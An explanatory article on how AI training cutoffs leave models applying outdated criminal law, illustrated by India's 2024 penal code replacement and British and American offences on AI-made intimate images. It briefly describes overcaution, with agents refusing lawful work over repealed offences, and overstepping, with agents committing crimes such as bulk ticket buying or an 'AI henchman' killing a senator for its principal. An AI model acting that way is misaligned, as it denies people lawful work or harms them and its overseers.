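# Tracking changes in criminal law after an AI model's training cutoff

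## Training cutoffs and the dates that decide what is a crime

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on text that its developer gathers up to a certain date, called the *training cutoff*. The training data contain little or nothing from after that date, so the model has no information about a later change in the law unless somebody supplies it. Legislatures create and abolish offences, raise and lower penalties, and often pass a statute long before it takes effect. A model that relies on its training alone can therefore give a *stale answer*, which applies a version of the law that the legislature replaced after the cutoff.

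Outdated knowledge of criminal law is riskier in an AI *agent* than in a chatbot. A chatbot may give bad advice, but an agent carries out tasks on a computer by itself, such as sending messages, moving money or running software, so it can break the law before anyone can correct it.

### The proposal for law-following AI

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, makes the fullest argument that agents should refuse to commit crimes. They define a law-following AI as one that loyally serves its principal (the person or body that gives it instructions) but refuses illegal actions even when the principal orders them. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so serves the principal and looks safe. They propose that legislatures place legal duties directly on agents, without granting them rights, and require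 developers to build agents that meet those duties, at least for high-stakes uses such as government.

Criminal law is central to the proposal because many crimes need only a computer and the usual deterrents do not reach an AI agent. In one of the article's scenarios, a president secretly orders a team of military cyber agents to kill a senator, and the agents take over the senator's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human soldier would have a duty to disobey that order and reason to fear prison for obeying it. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), the record of a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, states that an agent built only to carry out its principal's wishes would by default lack the fear of prison, concern for reputation and personal morality that restrain officials, and that immunity rules and pardons may protect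 the people who gave the order.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open exactly which laws an agent should follow, but they rank the central parts of criminal law, along with constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs), above niche rules, so the prohibition of murder matters more than that of jaywalking. This makes training cutoffs a little less of a problem, because the core of criminal law is also its most settled part, and the prohibition of murder is unlikely to be missing from any model now in use. Changes tend to come in less central areas, where legislators respond to new technology or rethink old prohibitions. But O'Keefe and colleagues call for duties of "similar breadth to the legal obligations applicable to humans", so an agent has to keep up with changes in those areas too.

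O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents that follow the law in general. They reject the design that earlier legal scholars mostly imagined, in which programmers translate a small, fixed set of rules into code before release, even if the rules are occasionally updated. When a legislature amends a hard-coded rule, a programmer has to edit the code, whereas an agent with a general disposition to obey the law has to find the new rule itself. Because models can already read statutes in ordinary language and use search tools to consult the "evolving corpus of statutes and case law", O'Keefe and colleagues infer that future agents will manage the core tasks, including "tracking relevant changes to the law" and consulting lawyers in hard cases.

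The test results they cite cover only part of that list. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time, while language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. Models have improved a great deal since. The workshop proceedings put GPT-5 almost twenty points above GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark and report several A+ grades for OpenAI's o3 on law school exams. But a test with a fixed answer key measures how well a model uses a rule, not whether it would stop using the rule after its repeal. The proceedings list "temporal stability" among the properties to check in any benchmark, and for a legal test that has to include whether the answer key is out of date.

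The article closes with a research agenda of ten questions. None concerns how an agent would learn of a new or repealed offence, and the workshop did not cover this either. Yet parts of the agenda assume that the agent would learn of such changes. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that legislatures will need new laws for AI agents over time, and any such law will come after the training of agents already in use. They also worry that a single district judge might change the interpretation of the law for every law-following agent at once, which could happen only if the agents learned of the ruling, and they suggest using panels of randomly chosen judges instead.

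### Where a model's knowledge stops

Developers usually leave a model's cutoff unchanged until they replace the model, because further training on recent text is often impractical and can damage earlier learning, an effect called catastrophic forgetting (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, *LLMLagBench*, 2025). Anthropic's specification page for one of its models, *Claude Fable 5*, gives January 2026 as the cutoff, June 9, 2026 as the release date and June 9, 2027 as the earliest retirement date. The model was therefore four months out of date at release and will be at least sixteen months out of date when it is retired. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs from August 2023 to January 2026 for the company's models and warns that they may not know of later events, so two agents in the same office can be working from different versions of the criminal law.

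A model's stated cutoff date is only a rough guide. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that a model's knowledge may run up to a few months past that date, and that some developers, including Mistral, don't state one. The release date is a firm upper limit on what the model knows, except for newer facts that the *operator*, the company or agency that deploys the model, writes into its standing instructions.

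Pęzik and colleagues compiled 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven per week, and put them to more than thirty models to find out where each model's knowledge actually ends. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and its grades closely matched those of two human graders. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to look for dates at which a model's scores dropped, and compared these dates with the cutoff the developer states and the one the model gives when asked.

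| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
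| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

GPT-4o's pattern is tidier than is typical. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. A statute from mid-2024 would fall well before its official cutoff, but in a period where its knowledge was patchy. GPT-OSS-120B has a different weakness. Every model was instructed to write "I don't know" where appropriate, but GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32 percent of the questions on events after September 2023 and answered the rest, mostly wrongly.

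The date when a model's knowledge ends also seems to depend on the subject. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as inflation figures, share prices and interest rate decisions. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on these fell to chance after mid-2021, more than two years before the last drop that Pęzik and colleagues found for the same model on news events. The two teams used different questions and different rules for locating a drop, which may explain part of the gap. Neither date establishes when that model's knowledge of criminal statutes ends. A model could well answer questions about a month's major news correctly but miss a minor offence from the same month that few newspapers covered.

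Asking a model whether it knows something does not settle whether it does. Qian and colleagues offered models each candidate answer in two versions, one claiming to know it and one admitting to a guess. GPT-5 was right on 76 percent of the facts that counted toward the score but claimed to know only 38 percent of the full set. Of the scored facts on which it admitted to guessing, it got 61 percent right. Llama-3.3-70B overstated its knowledge and kept claiming to know answers for seven quarters after it was no longer accurate. These facts were financial, but overconfidence is also the worse error in law, because an agent that overrates its knowledge may not search at all, while one that underrates it only runs an unnecessary search.

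Pęzik and colleagues saw that second failure in a question about workplace safety regulation, not criminal law. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for intervention. The model answered from older, less protective American thresholds, expressed no uncertainty, and left out that the European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024. The error may be partly one of jurisdiction, since the old thresholds were American and the new limit European. But the question contained no date or anything else that would have prompted a search for recent changes.

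A model has no clock, so it gets today's date only if the software around it supplies one. Even then, it may not apply that date consistently. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested which year a model treats as current by asking it directly and by having it continue phrases such as "In 2024 there", where the choice between "was" and "will" shows whether it treats that year as past. In thirteen models without chat training, the year implied by verb tense fell on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. Putting a different year in the prompt changed the stated year 94.6 percent of the time, but changed the year implied by tense only 1.7 percent of the time.

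That experiment was about verbs, so applying its result to statutes is a guess. The worrying case would be a law that passed before the cutoff and took effect after it. All the training texts would describe the offence as a future one, and a model that states today's date correctly might still write as though the law were not yet in force.

### The dates in the life of an offence

In an invented example, a parliament passes a statute in March 2024 that makes it a crime to sell software that imitates a living person's voice without consent. This is the statute's *passage*. The sale remains legal until *commencement* in October 2024, when the statute takes legal effect. Some statutes set this date in their own text, while others leave it to a minister's later order or start different parts on different days. An *amendment* in April 2025 raises the maximum sentence from two years to four, and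 a *repeal* in January 2026 removes the offence. Each version of the statute has a *validity window*, the dates between which it was in force. The window for the version with the two-year maximum runs from October 2024 to April 2025.

Suppose a trader sold a copy in November 2024 (the date of the *act*) and a court decides the case in June 2026 (the date of the *judgment*). The court cannot impose the four-year maximum because of *non-retroactivity*, the rule that nobody may be punished under a criminal law that the legislature made, or made harsher, after the act. The rule also protects anyone who sold the software in the summer of 2024, between passage and commencement. Both the United States Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights contain this rule. Legal systems differ far more in how they apply it to civil and administrative law, so an experiment on civil law is an imperfect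 stand-in for one on criminal law.

The repeal is a harder case because two rules can conflict. If the repealing statute has a *savings clause*, which preserves the old law for acts done, or cases begun, before the repeal, the court may still convict the trader. *Lex mitior*, Latin for "the milder law", favours the trader, because it gives an accused the benefit of a milder criminal law that took effect after the act, and abolishing the offence is the mildest change possible. Countries balance the two rules differently. Legislatures can also decide in advance which law governs situations that straddle a legal change, such as a trial that opens under the old statute and ends under the new one, by enacting a *transitional provision*.

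A model with a cutoff in June 2024 would have the text of this statute and perhaps its planned commencement date, but not the longer sentence or the repeal. If someone asked it in June 2026 whether selling such software is a crime, "yes" would be wrong, but the same answer would be right if the question were whether the November 2024 sale was a crime when it took place.

### Acting now and judging the past

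Those questions belong to different tasks. An agent deciding whether to act needs the law now in force in the place where it acts. As O'Keefe and colleagues note, OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, required models in February 2025 to "comply with applicable laws". For an action today, "applicable" means today's version. The provision's history hardly matters for this task, but upcoming changes sometimes do. An agent that schedules a mailing for next month should check the law that will be in force then, and an ongoing activity such as keeping files or running a website may become an offence while the agent is doing it.

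*Law-Following AI* suggests that an agent unsure of the law might predict how a court would rule and act accordingly. But the court would rule after the act, and under lex mitior a repeal in the meantime could spare the accused. O'Keefe and colleagues do not discuss whether an agent that foresees a repeal should go ahead, but their reasoning about a similar case suggests it should not. They would bar an agent from counting on bribed judges or a presidential pardon, since these affect the outcome of a case without bearing on whether the conduct is legal. The same reasoning seems to apply to an expected repeal, which does not make the conduct legal today.

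An agent may have to judge a past act when it reviews a company's old payments for compliance, drafts a report to the authorities, or advises someone under investigation. It needs the version of the law in force on the day of the act, which may be several versions old. It must then check the retroactivity rules to see whether any later change affects the result. An agent that relies only on current law can wrongly accuse someone of an offence that did not exist when the payment was made, or miss liability that a savings clause preserved after a recent repeal.

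Telling a model which date to assume may not be enough to make it ignore what it learned about later events. In the financial tests, Qian and colleagues instructed models to answer as they would have on an earlier day. The instruction reduced how often GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome from 39 percent to 1 percent, but its accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 percent. The instruction changed how the model described its answers but barely changed the answers themselves. Tests on law are needed to find out whether a model told to apply the law of 2023 sets aside what it learned about 2024.

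A single job may involve both tasks. Suppose an accounting agent finds a questionable transfer from two years ago, and its instructions call for an identical transfer this afternoon. The agent must judge the old transfer by the law in force when it was made, then use current law to decide whether to carry out the new one.

### The two basic errors

An agent that acts on outdated law can miss a new offence. For example, a ticket agency might use an agent with a January training cutoff. In July, a statute takes effect that makes it a crime to use software to buy concert tickets in bulk for resale. In August, the owner asks the agent for four hundred tickets. Based on its training data, such purchases are at worst a breach of the seller's terms, so the agent buys the tickets, which means it commits the crime or helps the owner commit it.

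A model can also miss a repeal that came after its training cutoff. For example, a country might have long made it a crime to publish opinion polls in the last week before an election, then abolished the offence in the spring. If a newspaper told its AI agent that autumn to post a new poll five days before the vote, the agent could refuse because it didn't know about the repeal, and the paper would lose a lawful story.

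The workshop proceedings use "underrefusal" for cases where an AI system assists destructive behaviour, and "overrefusal" for refusals that make the system less useful without any gain in safety. Lawfare adds that whether people accept law-following AI as a reasonable constraint may depend on how well developers avoid both errors when handling illegal requests. When a model's knowledge of the law is outdated, a wrongful refusal is easier to notice than a missed offence, because the user will probably complain and may point to the repeal. A user whose task is completed has little reason to complain, so a missed offence may go unnoticed until a prosecutor investigates.

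However, such a complaint is not a reliable correction, because an honest editor and a user seeking help with a crime could both write, "Parliament repealed that law last spring." The agent is easy to fool if it accepts every such claim, but it will keep enforcing repealed laws if it never accepts one. It needs a way to check that doesn't depend on the user's word. The need is greater because every copy of a model has the same cutoff and is liable to repeat the same mistake wherever it works.

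Updates can reach an agent from three sources. With *retrieval*, software fetches documents, for instance from the open web, when someone asks a question, and the model answers from them. Legal databases can supply the text of a provision and the period when it is in force, so a system can select the version for a chosen date. The operator can also put the new rules or the amended statute in the instructions that the model receives before it starts work.

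## India's replacement of its penal code in 2024

On 1 July 2024 India replaced the Indian Penal Code, the 1860 statute that defined most of the country's crimes, with the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita. New codes of criminal procedure and evidence took effect the same day. Parliament created some offences, dropped others, rewrote many of the rest and renumbered almost all of them. A model that had learned the old code well therefore became unreliable in several ways as soon as the new one took effect.

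The change was public long before it took effect. According to India Code's *The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023* (2023), the official text on the government's database of statutes, ministers introduced a bill in August 2023 and decided to withdraw it after a parliamentary committee reported in November. They then introduced a revised version, which became law on 25 December. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose knowledge ends in October 2023, came out about a month after the new code took effect, but its training data could have included only the bill that was later withdrawn. A model with a cutoff in the spring of 2024 could have been trained on the final text and the start date, but nearly every judgment, charge sheet and textbook in its training data would have applied the old code.

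### New, dropped and rewritten offences

Section 111 of the new code makes organised crime an offence. It covers "continuing unlawful activity", such as kidnapping, extortion, cybercrime or drug trafficking, that someone carries out for profit on behalf of a crime syndicate, using violence, threats or other unlawful means. Two people are enough for a syndicate. The activity must be an offence that carries at least three years in prison, and police must have filed more than one charge sheet (the document that sets out their case for trial) within the previous ten years. If someone died, the sentence is death or life imprisonment. Otherwise, it ranges from five years to life.

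Because of the condition about charge sheets, an agent needs the group's court record as well as a description of the conduct to tell whether section 111 applies. The wording does not limit the count to charge sheets filed after July 2024, so an offence created in 2024 may depend partly on events from 2016, although the new criminal activity must take place after the law took effect.

Section 112, on petty organised crime, is more likely to matter for ordinary computer work. A member of a group or gang who commits theft, cheating, unauthorised ticket selling, unauthorised betting or "any other similar criminal act" faces one to seven years in prison. An agent that relied on the old code when reselling tickets for such a group would miss this section. Even with the current text, an agent would have to guess what counts as "similar" until courts have decided enough cases.

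Some of the offences that are new to the code were already crimes. Section 113 covers terrorist acts, which the Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act of 1967 also punishes. It lets a senior police officer choose which law to use. Section 304 covers snatching, which it defines as a kind of theft. A model with outdated knowledge would correctly refuse to help with a terrorist attack or a bag snatching. It would make mistakes only if it had to name the offence or state the sentence, for example when drafting a police complaint.

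Section 69 punishes a man with up to ten years in prison if he has sex with a woman by deceit, or by promising marriage without meaning to keep the promise, and the act does not amount to rape. The Allahabad High Court's printed comparison of the two codes lists this section as new, along with sections 111 to 113. *Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita (BNSS) And Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS) Monthly Digest* (Sajeev, 2026), a summary of the rulings of September 2026, reports that the Supreme Court found no offence in breaking a promise of marriage that was genuine when the man made it, a reading the section's wording already suggested. The training data of a model with a January 2026 cutoff, such as Claude Fable 5, would include the section but not the ruling, and the model might treat a broken engagement as evidence of a crime.

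Dropped offences are harder to detect than new ones because a code does not normally list what it leaves out. The old code punished any attempted suicide with up to a year in prison. Section 226 of the new one punishes an attempt only if the person meant to force a public official to do something or to stop doing it. The old code's adultery offence has no counterpart in the new one. The Allahabad High Court's comparison includes a list of omitted provisions, and a model would learn more about dropped offences from that list than from the new code itself.

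The absence of an offence from the new code does not prove that the conduct is legal. The code leaves "special" laws (those on a particular subject) and local laws untouched, so another statute may still prohibit it. The code may also retain a related offence. For example, section 84 still punishes anyone who entices away a married woman so that she will have "illicit intercourse" with another man. A model could easily omit this offence if it only had information that adultery had been removed.

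Parliament also changed offences that it carried over from the old code. The maximum prison sentence for causing death by negligence rose from two years under section 304A of the old code to five under section 106 of the new one, but it remains two years for doctors who cause a death while performing a medical procedure. Someone convicted of theft for the first time, who took property worth less than 5,000 rupees and returns it, now gets community service, a punishment the old code did not have. The murder section has a new sub-section for groups of five or more who kill because of the victim's race, caste, language or similar characteristics, with the same penalties as for any other murder.

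Even official sources differ on whether section 152 of the new code is the old offence of sedition or a new one. Section 124A of the old code covered bringing the government into hatred or contempt. Section 152 covers exciting secession, armed rebellion or "subversive activities", or endangering the country's sovereignty and unity. The Allahabad High Court's chart pairs the two sections, while the statement of purposes that Home Minister Amit Shah attached to the bill describes section 152 as a new offence. A lawyer can reconcile the two descriptions, but a program that used the chart to convert old section numbers to new ones would attach decades of rulings on contempt for the government to an offence with a different definition. It could also miss the explanation in section 152 that protects people who express disapproval of government measures and seek to change them lawfully.

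### Real numbers, wrong crimes

The old code had 511 sections and the new one has 358, according to a primer on the Calcutta High Court's website. Most of the old section numbers therefore still exist, but they now refer to different offences.

| Section number | Old code | New code | Old offence's new section |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | Rioting | Waging war against the Government of India | 191 |
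| 302 | Murder | Wounding a person's religious feelings | 103 |
| 304 | Culpable homicide short of murder | Snatching | 105 |
| 307 | Attempted murder | Theft after preparing to cause death or injury | 109 |
| 324 | Hurting someone with a dangerous weapon | Mischief (damage to property) | 118 |

Section 302 is the best-known case. Indian lawyers, journalists and film-makers used the number as shorthand for murder for generations, and the Income Tax Department's web page *Section 302* still gives the old text, with its penalty of death or life imprisonment. In the new code, section 302 covers words, sounds or gestures intended to wound another person's religious feelings, and the maximum prison term is one year. If a model's answer mixes up the two, it could wrongly list death as a possible penalty for a religious insult.

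The opposite mistake is just as bad. Section 103 sets the punishment for murder in the new code, but in the old code it covered when a person may kill to defend property. A model trained before the change may mistake a new murder charge under section 103 for a legal defence to murder.

Software that checks a model's legal citations often looks up whether the cited provision exists. That catches invented sections, but "section 302 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita" exists, so a murder charge that wrongly cites it would pass. The new code ends at section 358 and has no sections with letters, so the check does catch old section numbers such as 420 and 498A. For other numbers, the checker has to compare the offence in the cited section with the facts of the case.

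Other Indian laws also refer to the old code, and Parliament did not rewrite each of them. Under a 2024 notification in The Gazette of India, the government's official journal, any mention of the old codes in other legislation is to be read as a mention of the new ones and their "corresponding provisions". A state law that still prints "section 302 of the Indian Penal Code" now refers to section 103 of the new code. Section 302 of the new code covers religious insults, so a program that updated the code's name but kept the number would produce a reference to the wrong offence.

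Developers also cannot solve the problem by making a model forget the old code, because Bangladesh still uses the Act that India repealed, the Penal Code of 1860 (Act 45 of 1860). *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them* (2026), a test of language models on Bangladeshi law in Bangla and English, includes it among the statutes that models must apply. Section 302 still refers to murder in Bangladesh, so an agent that works across the border needs to know both the country and the date to interpret the section number.

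Research datasets on Indian law also use the old section numbers. In "statute prediction", a model is given the facts of a case and predicts which sections apply. *PROSLEX* (2026), a dataset in which legal experts marked the passages that justify each section, and *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) both use sections of the old code as correct answers. These labels are right for the cases in the data, which are old. For example, section 302 is the correct answer for a man whom police arrested in 1987. But a developer who trained a model on such labels would be teaching it to give outdated answers for this year's cases.

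*PROSLEX* also includes an example in which GPT-4 correctly chose section 147 of the old code, rioting, but cited a passage about a fight to justify it. The expert had instead marked a passage in which the accused led a group that assaulted and threatened hospital staff. A model that has linked "147" to brawls without learning what rioting requires seems especially likely to keep using the number after its meaning has changed.

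Neither dataset measures how often models confuse the two codes, and few such measurements appear to exist. Researchers could easily test for this error by giving a model the same facts twice, dated 30 June and 1 July 2024, and asking for the code, the section and the maximum sentence. The right answers would differ for nearly every offence, so a model that ignored the date could not score well.

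### The hit-and-run clause

Section 106(2) of the new code sets a maximum sentence of ten years for a driver who causes a death by rash and negligent driving and then escapes without reporting it soon afterwards to the police or a magistrate. That is twice the maximum for causing a death by negligence in general. The provision appears in the official text like any other, but it has never been in force.

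The new code allows the government to choose its start date and to set different dates for different provisions, much as British and American lawmakers have staggered the start dates of their offences on AI-made intimate images. On 23 February 2024, the Ministry of Home Affairs (2024) used that power in a one-sentence notification that brought the code into force on 1 July "except the provision of sub-section (2) of section 106". Bar & Bench's *India's three new criminal laws replacing IPC, CrPC and Evidence Act* reported that the sub-section had set off protests in many parts of the country. According to ThePrint, the government had tried to calm drivers by explaining that anyone who could not stop at the scene could drive to a safe place, call the police from there, and face the lower maximum sentence of five years.

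In December 2024 the Ministry of Home Affairs (2024) confirmed to Parliament that the exception still stood. The exception also covered the matching entry in a schedule to the new procedural code. As of 26 October 2026 the sub-section had not taken effect, according to Hindustan Times' *2 years on, hit-and-run section of Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita yet to come* (2026). Police have used other charges in recent cases, and lawyers told the newspaper that the gap risks wrong charges and delays in holding drivers to account.

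A model can get this wrong even if it reads the official text closely. In the version that India Code published as on 6 October 2025, section 106(2) is on page 47, and nothing marks it as different from the provisions around it. The exception is in a footnote on page 16, attached to the word "date" in the section on commencement. Retrieval systems usually split a long document into short passages and give the model only those that match the question. A question about hit-and-run deaths would match page 47 but probably not the footnote, so the model would answer "ten years" and could quote the official source.

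A database with dates can contain the same mistake if its entries are too coarse. Hugging Face's *nyaya statute db*, a public dataset of Indian statutes, has one row per section and a single column for the effective date. Its "subsection" column is empty. Section 106 needs two entries because the general offence took effect on 1 July 2024 and the hit-and-run clause has no start date yet, so any single date would be wrong for one of them.

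The government can bring section 106(2) into force with another one-sentence notification, without changing the text of the code. A model that had correctly learned that the clause was dormant would then make the opposite error and understate the penalty. The clause would not apply retroactively to crashes before its start date, so an agent reviewing old accidents would need to keep the history of notifications as well as the latest one.

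### An act on 30 June 2024, a prosecution in 2025

Suppose a builder's carelessness brings down a wall and kills a passer-by on 30 June 2024, the old code's last day, and the police open a case in March 2025. The maximum sentence for causing death by negligence was two years under the old code and is five under the new one. Read on its own, section 358(1) of the new code, which repeals the old code, might suggest that nobody can prosecute the builder, because the old offence is gone and the new one was not in force on 30 June.

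Section 358(2), a savings clause, closes this gap. Under it, the repeal does not affect a liability incurred under the old code, the punishment for an offence against it, or any investigation or proceeding about that punishment. Prosecutors may start or continue such a proceeding after the repeal "as if that Code had not been repealed". The charge in 2025 is therefore under section 304A of the Indian Penal Code, and the builder faces at most two years in prison, which is also the limit under the principle of non-retroactivity.

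Section 358(3) could mislead a model here. It treats anything done "under the said Code" as done under the corresponding provisions of the new one. This more plausibly covers official steps, such as an order an authority made using powers from the old code, than offences. A loose reading would move the builder's act to section 106 and expose him to five years in prison. But section 358(2) refers to offences committed "against" the old code, and a careless builder does nothing "under" a penal code. If section 358(3) turned every old offence into a new one, the savings clause would have very little effect.

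Which procedure the police and the court must follow depends on the new procedural code, the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, not on section 358. Section 531 of the new code repeals its predecessor, as the law firm Nishith Desai Associates notes. New rules of procedure normally apply to the steps officials take after the rules begin, whenever the crime occurred. On that approach, an investigation that police open in March 2025 follows the new procedural code, even though the offence comes from the old penal code. For an investigation already under way on 1 July 2024, an agent would have to read the transitional terms of section 531 before answering.

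A correct document from 2025 can thus cite an offence under the 1860 penal code and a procedure under a 2023 law. An updating tool that replaced every mention of the Indian Penal Code in documents written after July 2024 would introduce an error here, and so would a model that had learned only that the old code "no longer applies".

The savings clause also preserves offences that Parliament dropped. On its wording, someone who attempted suicide on 30 June 2024 can still be punished, while someone who did so a day later cannot, unless the aim was to put pressure on an official. Some other legal systems would spare the first person under lex mitior, the principle that the more lenient law applies. An agent drafting a letter for that person would need the savings clause, the repealed section and any court rulings on leniency, but the current code contains only the savings clause.

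### When a court changes the law and the text stays

In 2018 India's Supreme Court struck down the offence of adultery in *Joseph Shine v. Union of India*. Section 497 of the old code had punished a man who had sex with another man's wife without the husband's consent, with up to five years in prison. The widely used legal search site Indian Kanoon still prints the section in full on its page *Section 497 in The Indian Penal Code, 1860*, followed by a note on the ruling. Parliament did not remove the section, so it stayed in the code until the whole code was replaced, more than five years after the ruling. A database built from statutes alone would show section 497 as valid until 30 June 2024.

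The savings clause does not revive the offence of adultery for acts before that date. It preserves liabilities incurred under the old code, and an unconstitutional section normally creates none. To apply the clause correctly, a model therefore needs information about a court ruling that appears in neither code.

The status of sedition was less clear. On 11 May 2022 the Supreme Court ordered that pending sedition trials stay on hold and wrote that it "hope[s] and expect[s]" the authorities not to open new cases, investigate or make arrests. SPRF's *Verdict on Sedition*, a commentary by an Indian research organisation, describes the order as highly unusual and stresses that it was temporary. The Court had not struck down the sedition provision, section 124A, and its order of 12 September 2023 in *S G Vombatkere Versus Union of India* (2023) shows that the challenge was still before it. The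 petitioners relied on the constitutional rights to free speech, equality, and life and liberty. Section 124A remained in the printed code throughout.

A model that read only statutes would overstate how harsh India's criminal law is. It would wrongly conclude that adultery was a crime in 2019, that police could freely bring sedition cases in 2023, and that a hit-and-run driver faces up to ten years in prison today. A compliance agent relying on the first of these errors in 2019 could have reported an employee to the police over an affair.

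Sedition is a harder case for a law-following agent than adultery. Adultery was no longer a crime after 2018, but sedition was still a crime after May 2022, even though the Court expected the police not to enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues' argument against counting on a pardon suggests that an agent should have kept treating sedition as an offence. The comparison is imperfect because a pardon may come from the same official who ordered the crime, whereas this suspension came from the court that was examining whether the offence was constitutional. An agent that cited section 124A in 2023 when refusing to publish a harsh article about the government would have been stricter than the Supreme Court wanted the police to be.

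A new national law can raise similar doubts about an older state law that nobody has amended. Sajeev (2026), in *Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita (BNSS) And Bhartiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS) Half-Yearly Digest*, reports that the Supreme Court will examine whether Uttar Pradesh's law against gangsters is "repugnant" to section 111, the new offence of organised crime. Under Indian constitutional law, a national law generally overrides a state law that is repugnant to it. If the Court finds a conflict, part of the state's criminal law could lose its force without any change to its text, and an agent that checked only for amendments would miss this.

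## British and American offences on AI-made intimate images

Britain and the United States introduced their offences on AI-made intimate images in stages between May 2025 and June 2026, whereas India switched to almost all of its new penal code in a single day. Asking an image model to undress a colleague in a holiday photograph could be legal or criminal depending on the date, the user's location and whether the user meant to publish the result.

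### Making or requesting an image in England and Wales

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 deals largely with data protection and digital identity, but section 138 adds two offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Under the new section 66E, a person commits an offence by intentionally creating a "purported intimate image" of someone else without that person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. The image must look like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state. Digitally undressing someone in an ordinary photograph fits the definition, but brightening a real nude photograph does not, because the new version shows nothing intimate that the original did not.

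Section 66F makes it an offence to request such an image, even if nobody creates it and wherever in the world the recipient is. The section refers to requests to "persons", so someone who types a prompt into an image model probably commits the creation offence rather than this one. Section 66F matters more for an AI agent that hires people. If a user told an agent to advertise on a freelance site for a fake nude of a named actor, the crime could be complete once the advertisement was online. Anyone charged with either offence has a defence if they can prove a reasonable excuse.

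The Act became law on 19 June 2025, when it received Royal Assent, according to DLA Piper's *UK commencement of the data protection provisions* (2026). Section 138 did not take effect that day because the Act left the section's start date to a minister. In a July 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2025), the government told Parliament that the section would start "in due course".

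Before the offence came into force, a public controversy broke out over people using Grok, the AI tool on X, to make sexualised edits of images. The law firm Wiggin says in *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) that this controversy prompted the government to act. In a January 2026 answer on Parallel Parliament, the justice minister Baroness Levitt instead explained the timing by saying that the criminal justice system had needed time to prepare.

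The start date is in a separate document, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026. A minister signed it on 15 January 2026, and its only operative sentence brings section 138 into force on 6 February. Levitt described that date as 21 days after signing, the standard practice for new offences. But 21 days after 15 January is 5 February, so a model that calculated the date from that description would be a day early. Most of the Act's data protection changes did begin on 5 February, so a search could easily turn up news reports that seem to confirm the wrong date.

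The maximum sentence also depends on commencement. It is six months for an offence committed before section 281(5) of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 comes into force, and 51 weeks for one committed afterwards. The 2025 Act refers to that section's commencement as still to come, more than twenty years after Parliament passed it. An agent must check whether the section has since come into force to state the maximum correctly.

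### The offence covering the tools

A second statute, the Crime and Policing Act 2026, received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. It bans "nudification" tools, the software used to make these images. Hanson and Levitt (2026) explain in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the government had announced the ban in its strategy on violence against women and girls, and added it to the bill after a member of the House of Lords proposed an amendment.

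Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 made it an offence, from 29 June 2026, to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images. A "thing" includes a program or an online service, and it is for that use if a reasonable person would consider it to be. The maximum sentence is three years, far more than for making a single image. It is a defence to have taken all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to make images of someone without their consent.

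This offence concerns coding agents more than image models. An agent that builds a nudification app for a customer may never produce an image, but since 29 June 2026 it has been a crime for the customer to have the app built. General-purpose image editors are harder to judge, because whether the offence covers them depends on how a reasonable person would see the product and on what its maker did to prevent abuse. The Home Office did not publish its police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), until 15 October.

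The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also contains a more serious offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, for tools that make child sexual abuse images. In late August 2026 the Act's official text still labelled this offence "Prospective", meaning that it had never come into force. A model might reasonably but wrongly guess that this ban took effect before the ban on less harmful tools. Making such images was already a crime under older law, so the gap concerned only the new offence for the tools.

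### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

American federal law targets the publication of these images through the TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025), which added offences to the Communications Act of 1934 and required websites and apps to remove intimate images. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) reports that Congress passed the bill on 28 April 2025 and the President signed it on 19 May. The criminal provisions took effect immediately, but platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty.

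The US federal offences cover knowingly publishing, or threatening to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including an AI-made fake. The maximum sentence is two years when the victim is an adult, according to Bailie (2026), *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a survey of such laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly. Someone who makes a fake and shows it to nobody does not commit the federal offence, but may commit a state one. Bailie lists Florida, where generating or soliciting such an image can bring five years in prison, and Texas, where producing one can bring a year.

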